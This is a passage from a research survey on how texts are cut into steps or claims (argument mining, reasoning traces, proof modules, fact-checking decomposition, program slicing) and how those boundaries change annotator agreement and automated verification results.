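The choice of measure can change a result a lot. Laali and colleagues tested a program that finds the two spans joined by a connecting word. Its F1 for finding both spans was 0.40 with exact matching and 0.65 when matching 70% of the tokens was enough. In one case the program had missed only the word "it", which is a complete failure under exact matching.

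### How well people agree

Trautmann and colleagues first asked three trained annotators to mark the shortest self-contained span that forms an argument. Their agreement on 160 sentences was only 0.51 (alpha). One annotator typically marked 9 words and another 16.

The researchers then added a template. Each span had to complete a grammatical sentence stating that the topic "should be supported" or opposed "because" of what the span says. Typical span lengths narrowed to between 15 and 17 words, and alpha rose to 0.61. The annotators had more practice by then, which may explain part of the rise, but the narrower range suggests that the template caused much of it. This is the clearest evidence that where a step ends depends partly on the rule annotators follow.

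These are the main results on longer units:

| Text | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents (Habernal and Gurevych) | Argument component | α = 0.48 |
| Web sentences (Trautmann and colleagues) | Free span | α = 0.51 |
| Web sentences (Trautmann and colleagues) | Free span that fits the template | α = 0.61 |
| Consultation (Lequeu and colleagues) | Topic, with half overlap | F1 = 0.72 |
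| Consultation (Lequeu and colleagues) | Topic, with exact match | F1 = 0.42 |

Researchers disagree about how good such figures are. Habernal and Gurevych call the agreement between their annotators substantial, while Trautmann and colleagues report the same agreement as 0.48 and call it rather low. An earlier project, in which annotators classified whole sentences from the web, reached 0.72 on a different chance-corrected scale. That task was easier because annotators didn't have to choose the boundaries.

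The French annotators usually agreed on roughly which passage makes a point, but only 42% of the units they marked had an exact counterpart. Lequeu and colleagues also report an average WindowDiff score of 0.09, where 0 means perfect agreement. WindowDiff is computed by sliding a window of 15 tokens along the text and checking whether both annotators put the same number of boundaries inside it. The score looks much better than 42% partly because a window with no boundary in either version counts as agreement, and contributions with only one or two units contain few boundaries.

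The annotators also disagreed about roles. F1 was 0.80 for solutions, 0.61 for premises and 0.52 for statements, and it rose to 0.78 when the researchers merged premises and statements into one class. A complaint that the trains are always late, for example, can be a statement on its own or the reason for a proposal. If a scheme splits the text wherever the role changes, disagreement about roles can also lead to disagreement about boundaries.

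#### Programs compared with people

Early programs were poor at locating exact boundaries, as the 0.40 from 2016 shows. A year later, Ajjour and colleagues compared several designs on three collections of argumentative text and got the best average results from neural networks that read in both directions. By 2019, the best system that Trautmann and colleagues tested scored 0.72 for spans on familiar topics, slightly above the 0.71 for people, and 0.65 on unfamiliar topics. Spans again had to overlap by more than half to count as a match.

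Lequeu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.75 on the French units, and a much smaller French model trained on the annotations scored 0.82. The same kind of overlap score between people was 0.72. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models, so these figures probably understate what a program can do now.

A trained program may match annotators better than they match one another because it has learned their most common habits, so the 0.82 is weak evidence that the boundaries are in the text. The 0.75 is more interesting because GPT-4.1 had only a prompt. It suggests that a reader who knows what kind of unit to look for can find roughly the same passages as the annotators, even if the exact ends are a matter of convention.

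### When the sentence ends disappear

Much of this agreement depends on full stops. Trautmann and colleagues gave their annotators one sentence at a time, so no span could run past a sentence end. To see how much their programs relied on these boundaries, they joined all the sentences on each topic into one long text and had the programs read it through a moving window of 45 tokens. Most windows contained pieces of several sentences. These are the F1 scores for finding spans:

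| What the program learned from | Topics | Separate sentences | Joined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Familiar | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Whole sentences | Familiar | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Marked spans | New | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Whole sentences | New | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The programs trained on spans lost a little under a fifth of their score, while those trained on whole sentences lost more than half. The test is harder than most real text because neighbouring sentences came from unrelated web pages and gave few clues about where a thought ended. Still, transcribed speech and hurried chat messages often lack reliable full stops, and a checker that works sentence by sentence would perform poorly on them.

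Sentences also include text that isn't part of any argument. In sentences that contained an argument, the marked spans covered only 69.9% of the tokens. There were 10.5% more spans than sentences containing an argument, a smaller difference than the uniform example might suggest. For this kind of text, a sentence is usually about the right size but often includes words that a checker doesn't need to judge.

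### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model's working differs from an essay because it includes plans, doubts and corrections. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns this working into a graph, with links for moves such as drawing a conclusion, carrying out a plan or contradicting an earlier step. A unit is normally one sentence. The paper divides a sentence only if its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", where the first clause draws a conclusion and the second plans a check.

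Reported agreement between people was very high on 31 traces, with an alpha of 0.89 for the job of each unit and 0.92 for the links. But all the annotators worked from traces that one of the researchers had already divided into units, so the figures don't show that people would choose the same units themselves.

A language model chose the boundaries for a larger set of 1,260 traces. Lee and colleagues compared its choices with the human ones on a test set. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one side divided a sentence and the other didn't. The model was the one that divided the sentence in 64.2% of these cases.

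The 95.6% agreement is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. Because no unit may be longer than a sentence, annotators have to cut at every sentence end and can disagree almost only about whether to cut within a sentence. Without the length limit, one annotator could attach a remark to the sentence before it and another to the sentence after it.

Lee and colleagues also judged from reading examples that the mismatches had little effect on the graph. In their example, a person divided a sentence in two and the model left it whole. The split added a link between the two halves but didn't change the links to the rest of the trace. They don't count how many links or verdicts changed.

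### When a disputed boundary matters

An agreement score doesn't show whether a disagreement would affect a check. Suppose a third annotator marks the same five Mill Street components as the first, but starts two of them one word earlier, at "so" and "and". Compare this with the second annotator, who kept the last sentence whole:

| Difference from the first annotator | Exact F1 | F1 with half overlap |
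|---|---|---|
| Includes "so" and "and" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the last sentence whole | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The extra words are harmless, because every error stays in the corresponding unit. Keeping the last sentence whole is worse, because the cost and the unsupported claim about paying for itself then get a single verdict. Yet exact matching scores the harmless difference lower. Half overlap ranks the two correctly here, but 0.89 still looks very good for a disagreement where the verdict doesn't show which half of the sentence is wrong.

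When one annotator's units fit entirely inside the other's, as they usually do in the ReasoningFlow comparison, the coarser division locates an error less precisely but doesn't move it to a different part of the text. A test based on the number of the first wrong step can still give a wrong result, because an extra cut early in a solution turns step 7 into step 8. Comparing the marked text instead of the numbers avoids this.

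The risk is greater when boundaries cross. Suppose one annotator divides the Mill Street advice by sentence, which puts the false 20% visitor figure and the faulty inference about earnings in the same unit. Another gives the 20% its own unit and groups the shops' earnings with the £300,000 in the next, because both are premises for the claim that the closure pays for itself. If the writer corrects only the visitor figure, the first annotator still rejects the same unit, while the second accepts the unit containing the figure and rejects the one after it.

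Where a text is divided can also affect whether a checker looks for an error. On mathematics and science problems, Lee and colleagues had a language model judge only the units that contain inferences, because they hold that a plan or a passing reaction can't be wrong. If someone left the sentence about x being 17 undivided and labelled it a plan, the model wouldn't check whether the value of x was right.

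This also affects PRMs. Lee and colleagues report that between 24% and 51% of the errors that leading PRMs flagged in these traces were on plans or reactions. They count this as a failure of the PRMs, but some of those flags may be sensible, because a plan can be unreasonable and PRM800K's labellers could mark a line negative for that.

Many errors in a long trace have no effect on the answer, wherever the step boundaries fall. By following the links, Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the faulty units in reasoning models' traces had no connection to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% led to a right answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These shares depend on the automatic judge. When people reviewed 153 of the errors it flagged, they fully agreed with 61.4% and partly agreed with another 19.0%. A finished essay has fewer abandoned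 lines of thought, so misplacing an error probably matters more there.

### Units in training on open-ended writing

Developers have begun to reward parts of open-ended answers without waiting for agreement on what the parts are. In *OpenPRM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use sentences. They sample 64 answers to each prompt, score every answer with existing outcome reward models, and merge nearly identical sentences from different answers into shared points on a tree. The value of a point P is the average score of all the answers that pass through it:

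V(P) = (sum of the scores of answers through P) / (number of answers through P)

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If the first two share an opening sentence, that sentence gets their average, 0.8. If the other two share a different opening, it gets 0.3, and the PRM learns to score the first opening higher. A sentence's value reflects how well answers containing it tend to do, so a dull but true opening can get a high value because of what follows it.

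The merging is also crude, because the program counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. "The city should close Mill Street" and "The city should not close Mill Street" differ by only four characters, including the space, so the program might merge them, depending on its threshold.

The method did help on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. One model scored 91.1 after training on pairs from the tree, compared with 88.4 after training on pairs of whole answers. Two other models gained 1.7 and 0.4 points. But RewardBench compares whole answers, so these results don't show that the scores for single sentences are right.

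In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward parts of the thinking that comes before the finished text. A language model extracts each passage in which the writer model identifies a problem in its draft and proposes a solution. A judge checks whether the problem is real, whether the proposed change fits the marking criteria, and whether the final text makes that change. A passage scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise, and the process reward is the average of these scores. This reward counts only if the final text at least ties with a reference answer.

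Nobody marks these passages by hand, yet their boundaries affect the reward. Suppose the thinking contains three of them, two good and one bad:

| What the extracting model does | Average |
|---|---|
| Keeps the three passages separate | (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 |
| Joins the bad passage to a good one, and the result fails | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 |
| Splits a good passage into two that both pass | (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.50 |

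The thinking is the same in all three cases. These differences may partly average out over thousands of examples, unless the writer model learns a style that the extracting model tends to split favourably.

Adding the process reward raised the score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, from 82.2 to 83.8 and shortened the thinking by about 20%. The quality of the passages improved more, from 0.66 to 0.81, but Liu and colleagues measured this with the same three questions they had used as the reward.

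OpenPRM's unit matches the simplest scheme in argument mining and has the same weakness with two-sided sentences. The passages in *R2-Write* don't match any of the annotated units. ReasoningFlow would normally treat noticing a problem and planning a solution as two linked units. The schemes for finished prose have no similar unit, because these passages are part of the model's working and don't appear in the essay.

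## Whether smaller pieces expose more errors: proofs and factual claims

People who mark up the same essay often agree on which passage makes a point but disagree about where it ends. One way to choose between their boundaries is to see which ones help a checker find errors. A fair test would keep the texts, the errors and the checker the same and change only where the texts are divided. Few experiments do this, because dividing a text differently also changes how often the checker runs and how much it reads each time.

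Checking smaller pieces may expose more errors because language models tend to do worse at a task as the input gets longer, an effect researchers call context rot. A checker that reads a 30-page proof all at once may need a definition from page 2 to judge an inequality on page 25. If it receives only the inequality and the definition, it has much less to search through.

### A proof as a set of modules

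Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a method around this idea. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules in ordinary mathematical prose. Each module is a triple

(P, c, π)

where P is the set of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the proof of c. A module resembles a single inference with its premises written out, but it can be larger, since π may run to several moves.

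Two structures connect the modules. The first is a dependency graph, like those described earlier, which links each module to the modules whose conclusions its proof uses. The second is a set of trees in which each module inherits the premises of every module above it. For example, if a proposition begins "let S be a finite set", the lemmas below it can use S without introducing it again.

The checker judges one module at a time. It reads the available premises, the conclusion, the proof and the statements of any results the proof cites, but not the proofs of those results. It assumes the cited results are true and checks that the module applies them correctly.

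One solution to a 2024 olympiad problem shows how splitting a proof into smaller pieces can help expose errors. An early result establishes that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma cites this result as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first statement. The lemma's module puts the cited result next to the proof that misuses it, and the checker rejected the lemma.

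Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the checker has to read. Suppose that the premises, conclusion and proof of a module are each at most L characters long, and that no module has more than D others above it. A proof with n modules then needs a number of calls proportional to n, and the input to each call is at most a constant times

L(L + D + 1)

A longer proof therefore needs more calls but not longer ones. The argument is mostly counting. A module inherits premises from at most D others, and it can cite at most L others, because each citation takes at least one character. With the module itself, that makes at most L + D + 1 items, each of length at most L. The rest of the argument relies on a known result about what a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can compute.

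The limit is very loose. With L = 1,000 and D = 2, it already exceeds a million characters, which is longer than most proofs. More importantly, the limit doesn't depend on n, and in the experiments the average input per module did not grow with the length of the proof. However, the theorem assumes a good set of modules and doesn't show that a shorter input leads to a more accurate verdict.

### What the rewriting adds and what the cutting adds

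The full procedure has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a theorem with propositions and lemmas below it. Its instructions forbid it to repair mistakes. The same model compares each part with the original and tries again if the meaning has changed, for up to three attempts in all.
2. The model checks each module separately and describes any error it finds.
3. A calibrator, which is another call to the same model, reads the original solution, the rewrite and the list of errors. It decides which errors are really in the original and gives a verdict on each original step.
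4. These stages can run several times. A step counts as wrong if any run marks it wrong.

Only the second stage has short inputs. The model still has to read the whole proof to rewrite it and to calibrate the verdicts, so context rot can affect those stages.

The main test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad and university competition problems, with a label for each of their 1,860 steps. In the baseline, the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the whole solution and judged every step in a single call. After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the module method marked 28% fewer correct steps as wrong.

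Barkallah and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No check that the rewrite is faithful | Slightly worse than the full procedure, for about a quarter less cost |
| One call reads the rewrite and the original steps together | Worse than the full procedure, better than the baseline |
| Errors in modules count as errors in the original, with no calibrator to judge them | Worse than the baseline |
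| Original steps judged one at a time, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision but much lower recall per call |
| Original steps judged one at a time, with only the problem in view | Worse on both precision and recall than with the whole solution in view |

The fourth row best isolates the effect of splitting a solution into steps, because the checker saw the same solution as the baseline but judged one step per call. The average solution has 9.3 steps, and the checker needed six passes, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall that the baseline got from one call. Its flags were more often right, so splitting had raised its threshold for flagging an error. One possible reason is that most single steps are correct, while a model that reads a whole competition solution may treat a mistake somewhere as likely.

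In the second row, the solution was rewritten but not cut up, and one call did all the checking. This still beat the baseline, so setting out the premises helped even when the model judged everything together. There were 9.9 modules per solution on average, which means they weren't smaller than the original steps, so finer granularity can't explain the advantage of the full procedure. The content of each piece seems to matter more than its size.

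The checker that saw only the problem and one step was at an unfair disadvantage, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, and this checker couldn't see the earlier steps. But a person who checks an essay sentence by sentence, out of context, would have the same disadvantage.

Without the calibrator, the checker made exactly the same objections to the modules as in the full procedure, but accepting them all without review gave worse results than not dividing the solution. Some objections concerned the rewrite rather than the solution, and rewriting any text before checking it carries this risk. Others concerned omissions that mathematicians would accept. Sun's agent, in the study of 21 proofs, needed a separate review of suspected flaws for a similar reason. The calibrator also regrades every original step and can flag errors that the module checks missed,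 so some of the improvement may come from this extra reading of the whole solution. Adding a calibrator to the baseline would show how much, but Barkallah and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Longer proofs

If context rot is the problem, splitting texts into pieces should help most when they are long. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. These papers have no numbered steps, so a checker had to name the faulty lemma or theorem. Both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors even after eight runs, but the module method found more of them and raised fewer other objections.

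They also used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A flag counted only if it gave the right place and the right reason. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the module method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for reading the whole proof. Further runs raised the module method's recall to 0.71 but barely changed the baseline's. Both results fit the explanation from context rot. However, the single-run difference in recall amounts to about three of the 24 errors.

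### Checking a proof in halves

A simpler method cuts the proof without rewriting it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, run several checks on a proof and reject it if any of them finds an error. They compare three ways to arrange the checks:

- The checker reads the whole proof n times.
- A program divides the proof into chunks of at most k lines, and the checker judges each chunk once.
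- The checker judges the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, and a lower limit on chunk size prevents very small pieces.

The checker still receives the full proof as context when it judges a chunk, so a cut in the middle of an argument does little harm. With n rounds, the halving method makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, so three rounds take up to seven.

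Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems, counting a solution as correct only if human graders had given it full marks. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Measure | One check of the whole proof | Three rounds of halving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| Flawed proofs rejected | about 0.68 | 0.842 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

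Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two rows, and the figure of 0.68 follows from the two figures around it.

Checking the whole proof more times also helped. Twelve such checks scored 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 for halving, but used five times as many tokens. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, halving scored 0.79, while twelve whole-proof checks scored 0.77 and used about three and a half times as many tokens. In this experiment, smaller pieces mainly reduced the number of tokens needed for checking.

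The gain also depends on rejecting a proof after a single objection. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of detecting a certain error, independently of the others. At least one of seven checks will detect it 92% of the time, but a majority will detect it only 13% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed their results. However, the single-objection rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 3% of the time, seven checks will reject 19% of correct proofs.

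#### Were the rejected proofs correct?

Halving lowered the share of correct proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted by nearly seven percentage points. To see whether these rejections were mistakes, Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections that four models had made to supposedly correct proofs:

| Checker | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
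| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of the proofs in the GPT-5-mini sample contained a critical error that the original graders had missed, so the fall in acceptance overstates the harm, at least for the stronger models. With the Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections raised under the same procedure were baseless. Huang and colleagues did this review themselves, and the samples are small.

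They also tried the method in a problem-solving system where Gemini 3 Pro revised its solutions in response to the checker's objections. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 13 points out of 42 without a checker, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 with halving. Halving again used fewer tokens than the repeated checks. Most of the difference in scores came from two problems, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

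### Factual claims: simpler pieces, more noise

In fact-checking, the checker usually judges each claim without its surrounding text. Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text into such claims improves the final verdict on it. They compared unsplit texts with the same texts split by different prompts. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%:

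| Text | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

The VeriScore prompt extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It produced about 5 claims per ChatGPT answer, while the FActScore prompt produced nearly 9. Splitting hurt most when a fairly good checker judged short texts.

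Hu and colleagues explain this as a gain in accuracy against added noise. If A(k) is a checker's accuracy on an input of complexity k, the benefit of splitting is

A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e)

where k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d is the average complexity of the pieces. The noise terms are e, the chance that poor evidence spoils the verdict on the unsplit text, and E, the chance that bad evidence or bad splitting spoils the verdict after the split. E is usually larger, because every piece needs its own search.

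Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak checker that goes from 60% accuracy on whole texts to 80% on pieces gains 11 percentage points overall, from 57% to 68%. A strong checker that goes from 85% to 90% loses about 4 points, from 81% to 77%. The formula fits the pattern in the results, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e, so it can't yet be used to predict when splitting will help.

Some of the noise is avoidable. Hu and colleagues found that decomposers lose context, leave references vague, repeat information or change the meaning. Hu and colleagues then had a model look for these faults and revise the split. On the ChatGPT answers, with the FActScore prompt and GPT-4o-mini, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the score for unsplit text.

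#### How many pieces?

The most direct test of granularity varied both the length of the text and the number of pieces. Hu and colleagues took sentences from answers by Bing Chat, combined them into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and told a model to split each text into an exact number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores for the final verdict:

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | Best result | Nine claims |
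|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 (unsplit) | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

Splitting helped with longer texts, but the best score at each length came with no more claims than sentences, a much coarser split than FActScore's atomic facts. These scores are for a single verdict on the whole text, so a finer split that slightly lowers them may still be useful if the writer needs to know which date is wrong.

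### A different best size for each checker

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* looks for the best piece size by varying atomicity, defined as log₂ of the number of facts in a piece. The researchers started with single facts that people had marked (atomicity 0) and repeatedly merged them in pairs until each claim held sixteen. They also split single facts further, to an atomicity of −1, but some of the resulting pieces were trivial, such as "String exists" from the claim that *The String* is a collection of poetry.

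They measured a checker's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". The two checkers mentioned earlier were most confident at levels 0 and 2, and a third peaked at level 1. Changing the instructions could also move a model's peak. So there may be no single best size for a claim, even for one kind of text.

The researchers then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On claims with two or four facts, the checker's confidence was 0.07 higher on average than with fixed splitting methods. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on text from Perplexity, but results were much worse on text from ChatGPT. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, the trained splitter was less accurate than all four fixed methods under each of the checker's three sets of instructions. With retrieved evidence,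 its accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the fixed methods.

The way the verdicts combine probably explains this. A claim passes only if every piece passes, so it is hard for a claim with many pieces to pass. With one set of instructions, all four fixed methods scored 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of them scored 0.392 on Perplexity's. These scores make sense if the methods rejected every claim and 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the Perplexity claims were false. A splitter whose pieces pass more often would then do better on Perplexity's text and worse on ChatGPT's, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones. The gain of 0.12 is therefore doubtful evidence that the network found the right size.

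### Evidence for each piece

Even a well-chosen claim is hard to check if its evidence is buried among evidence for other claims. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied this with 399 complex claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news. A model split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators then judged each one and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, gave the final verdict on the original claim:

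| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The original claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Small claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

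Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each small claim has matching evidence and a reliable verdict. In the last row, matching evidence alone gave a slightly worse result than no split. The best result required correct verdicts on the parts, which a real system has to predict. When the model used its own verdicts, F1 was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

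They also suggest that a checker should leave doubtful parts unverified instead of guessing. This is sensible, but their evidence for it is thin. One checker left 35.0% of the small claims unverified and another left 15.8%, yet with matching evidence their verdicts led to similar final scores of 0.584 and 0.596. The more cautious checker identified only 3.9% of the false parts, compared with 31.4% for the other.

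### Splitting the answer or the reference

A list of the claims in an answer has no entry for anything the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much this matters. A model compared an answer with a reference text and called it supported, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. On one set of 400 answers, half were exact copies of the reference and the rest covered only half of its points. The accuracy depended greatly on which text the model split into claims:

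| Text split | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Neither | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. When it split the reference and looked for each point in the answer, it recognised 87%, using about 28% more tokens than when it split nothing. In a smaller test, Zhang instructed models to consider completeness as well when they split the answer, but they still did worse than models that split nothing.

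The order changes when the errors are false statements. On a set of answers that included common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least as well as leaving it whole. The advantage was clear for Gemini Flash Lite (96.3% compared with 93.0%), but for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 it could easily be due to chance.

Whether to count an omission as an error is partly a choice. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. One gave only the date the 13th Amendment was ratified, though the reference also covered its passage. Under these labels, splitting the answer did best and splitting the reference did worst with all three models, although each difference was only one or two answers.

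Advice about Mill Street has no reference text to split. A checker could instead list the topics the advice should cover, such as deliveries to the shops and traffic on nearby streets, and look for each one. The three sentences mention neither topic, and splitting them more finely would not reveal the omissions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in the context each piece keeps. Without enough context, a checker can miss an error that depends on an earlier passage, or reject a sound claim because a reference has become vague. Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by showing the checker the full proof every time, but this doesn't shorten its input. Barkallah and colleagues keep the input short by having the rewriting model select the context for each module, so the result depends on how well it does this.

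The rule for combining verdicts can also reverse the effect of a finer cut. If every piece has to pass, each extra piece adds another chance of rejecting a true text by mistake, much as the product of step scores can fall when steps are cut more finely. Hu and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which accepts a text if the harmonic mean of its scores is above 0.5. Finer pieces make this rule accept more false texts. Suppose one claim is clearly false and scores 0.1, while all the others score 0.9. With four claims the harmonic mean is 0.30 and the text fails, but with eleven it is 0.52 and the text passes.

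Whether splitting helps also depends on how strong the checker is relative to the length and difficulty of the text. Hu and colleagues found that weaker checkers tended to gain more from splitting. On the proofs, stronger models benefited as well. On 35 of the research papers, the module method beat whole-paper reading with the small, medium and full versions of GPT-5.4. A research paper is long and hard even for a strong model, whereas the Wikipedia claims averaged 34 tokens, so a good checker could judge them whole. As models improve, splitting will probably stop being worthwhile for texts of moderate length, though it may still help with very long ones.

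## Whether a step must be continuous text: code

Lines, sentences and paragraphs are continuous stretches of text, but the premises of one inference can be pages apart. Programs are a good place to test whether a unit can be scattered like this, because software can divide them exactly into tokens (here names, numbers and symbols), lines, blocks and functions, and can also work out which statements affect a given value. Researchers don't need annotators to agree on the boundaries first, as they do with essays, so they can test directly which structure helps a checker most.

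### A bill for one night too many

Suppose a hotel uses this program, where the text after each # describes a function:

```
1   def days(start, end):         # days from start to end, counting both
2       return (end - start).days + 1
3   def cost(nights):             # price at £100 a night
4       return nights * 100
5   def book(start, end, guest):  # greets the guest and returns the bill
6       length = days(start, end)
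7       greeting = "Welcome, " + guest
8       send(greeting)
9       total = cost(length)
10      return total
```

A guest who arrives on 3 June and leaves on 5 June stays two nights and should pay £200. The function `days` counts 3, 4 and 5 June and returns 3, and the function `cost` multiplies its input by £100. Both functions match their descriptions, but together they charge the guest £300.

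Whether a checker finds this fault depends on the unit it judges:

| Unit | What a checker can decide | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Whether a name or symbol is allowed here | No |
| Line | Whether the line is well formed and does what it appears to do | No. Line 9 doesn't show that `length` counts days |
| Block, such as a loop | Whether the block repeats or branches correctly | No. The program has no loop or branch |
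| Function with tests | Whether its outputs are right for the inputs tried | Yes for `book`, but `days` and `cost` pass |
| Changed region | Whether an edit does what its author intended | No, if the edit only added "+ 1" to line 2 and updated the description |
| Whole commit, a set of changes saved together | Whether the changes fit together | Only if it includes both functions or the checker tests the whole program |
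| Slice for `total` | Whether the program computes the bill correctly | Yes, if the checker knows that the stay is two nights |

A function with tests comes closest to a natural unit. Its author chose where it starts and ends, and gave it a name, inputs and usually an output. A test runs the function on some input and compares the result with the expected one, so whether it passes doesn't depend on how someone reads the code. Most single lines can't run alone because they use values from earlier lines.

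But a test catches this error only if someone thinks to test `book` as well as the two smaller functions, and knows that the right answer is £200. A programmer who ran the program and copied its answer into the test would record £300 as correct. A failed test of `book` also doesn't show where to fix the code. Removing "+ 1" from line 2 would correct the bill but break any calendar that relies on `days` to count both dates.

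### Slices

A slice contains all the statements that can affect a chosen value, wherever they are in the program. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) defines it using a pair ⟨i, V⟩, where i is a statement and V is a set of variables to watch just before that statement runs. A slice is a program made by deleting statements from the original, and it gives the same values for V at that point whenever the original program finishes. For the pair ⟨10, {total}⟩ in the hotel program, the slice can omit lines 7 and 8 because the greeting doesn't affect the bill.

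No method can always find the smallest slice, so Weiser used an approximation:

1. Work backwards from the watched variables, keeping every statement that sets one of them or sets a variable that helps compute one.
2. Add any branch, such as an "if", that decides whether a kept statement runs.
3. Watch the variables in that branch's condition too, and repeat until there is nothing new to add.

A slice can keep more statements than necessary, but it shouldn't drop one that matters. In the largest of four Fortran programs, slices averaged 100 of the 380 lines. A 15-line matrix multiplication routine hardly shrank, because nearly every statement affected the result.

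Slices also overlap, unlike lines or functions. In a student's compiler with about 500 executable statements, the same 115 statements appeared in every slice that did anything substantial. An error in one of those statements could make every such slice fail, and multiplying the slices' scores would count that error many times. Slices therefore don't fit Sullivan and Koller's definition of a PRM, which divides a text into consecutive stretches.

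Weiser also tested whether programmers already think in slices. In the experiment, 21 experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines, and they found 59 of the 63 bugs. They then saw fragments of about ten statements, with the variable names changed, and rated how likely it was that each fragment came from one of the programs. Each program supplied five fragments:

- the continuous stretch around the bug
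- a continuous stretch from elsewhere
- part of the slice for the wrong output
- part of a slice unrelated to the bug
- a scattered fragment made from every third or fourth statement

The programmers recognised the relevant slice in almost half of the 63 cases. They did not recognise the continuous stretches significantly more often, and they recognised the other scattered fragments much less often. The relevant slice shared few statements with the continuous stretches, so memory of those stretches is unlikely to explain the result. This is good evidence that people connect scattered statements when they debug, but the experiment didn't test whether showing someone a slice helps them find a bug.

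Never Work in Theory's *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) describes a later study that addresses that last point more directly. The study compared dynamic slices, which contain only the statements that affected a value in a particular run, with statistical debugging, which ranks places in the code by how strongly running them is associated with failure. In programs with one fault, the slice led to the fault sooner for 66% of the bugs, but statistical debugging did better in programs with several faults. The best approach was to check at most five of the top-ranked places and then switch to slices, which meant examining 15% of the code on average, or about 30 lines.

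Slices are therefore more useful for tracing an error that someone has already noticed than for deciding what to check, because a checker needs a suspicious value to start from. In the hotel program, there is no obvious reason to slice on `total` until somebody questions the £300.

### Faults that depend on code elsewhere

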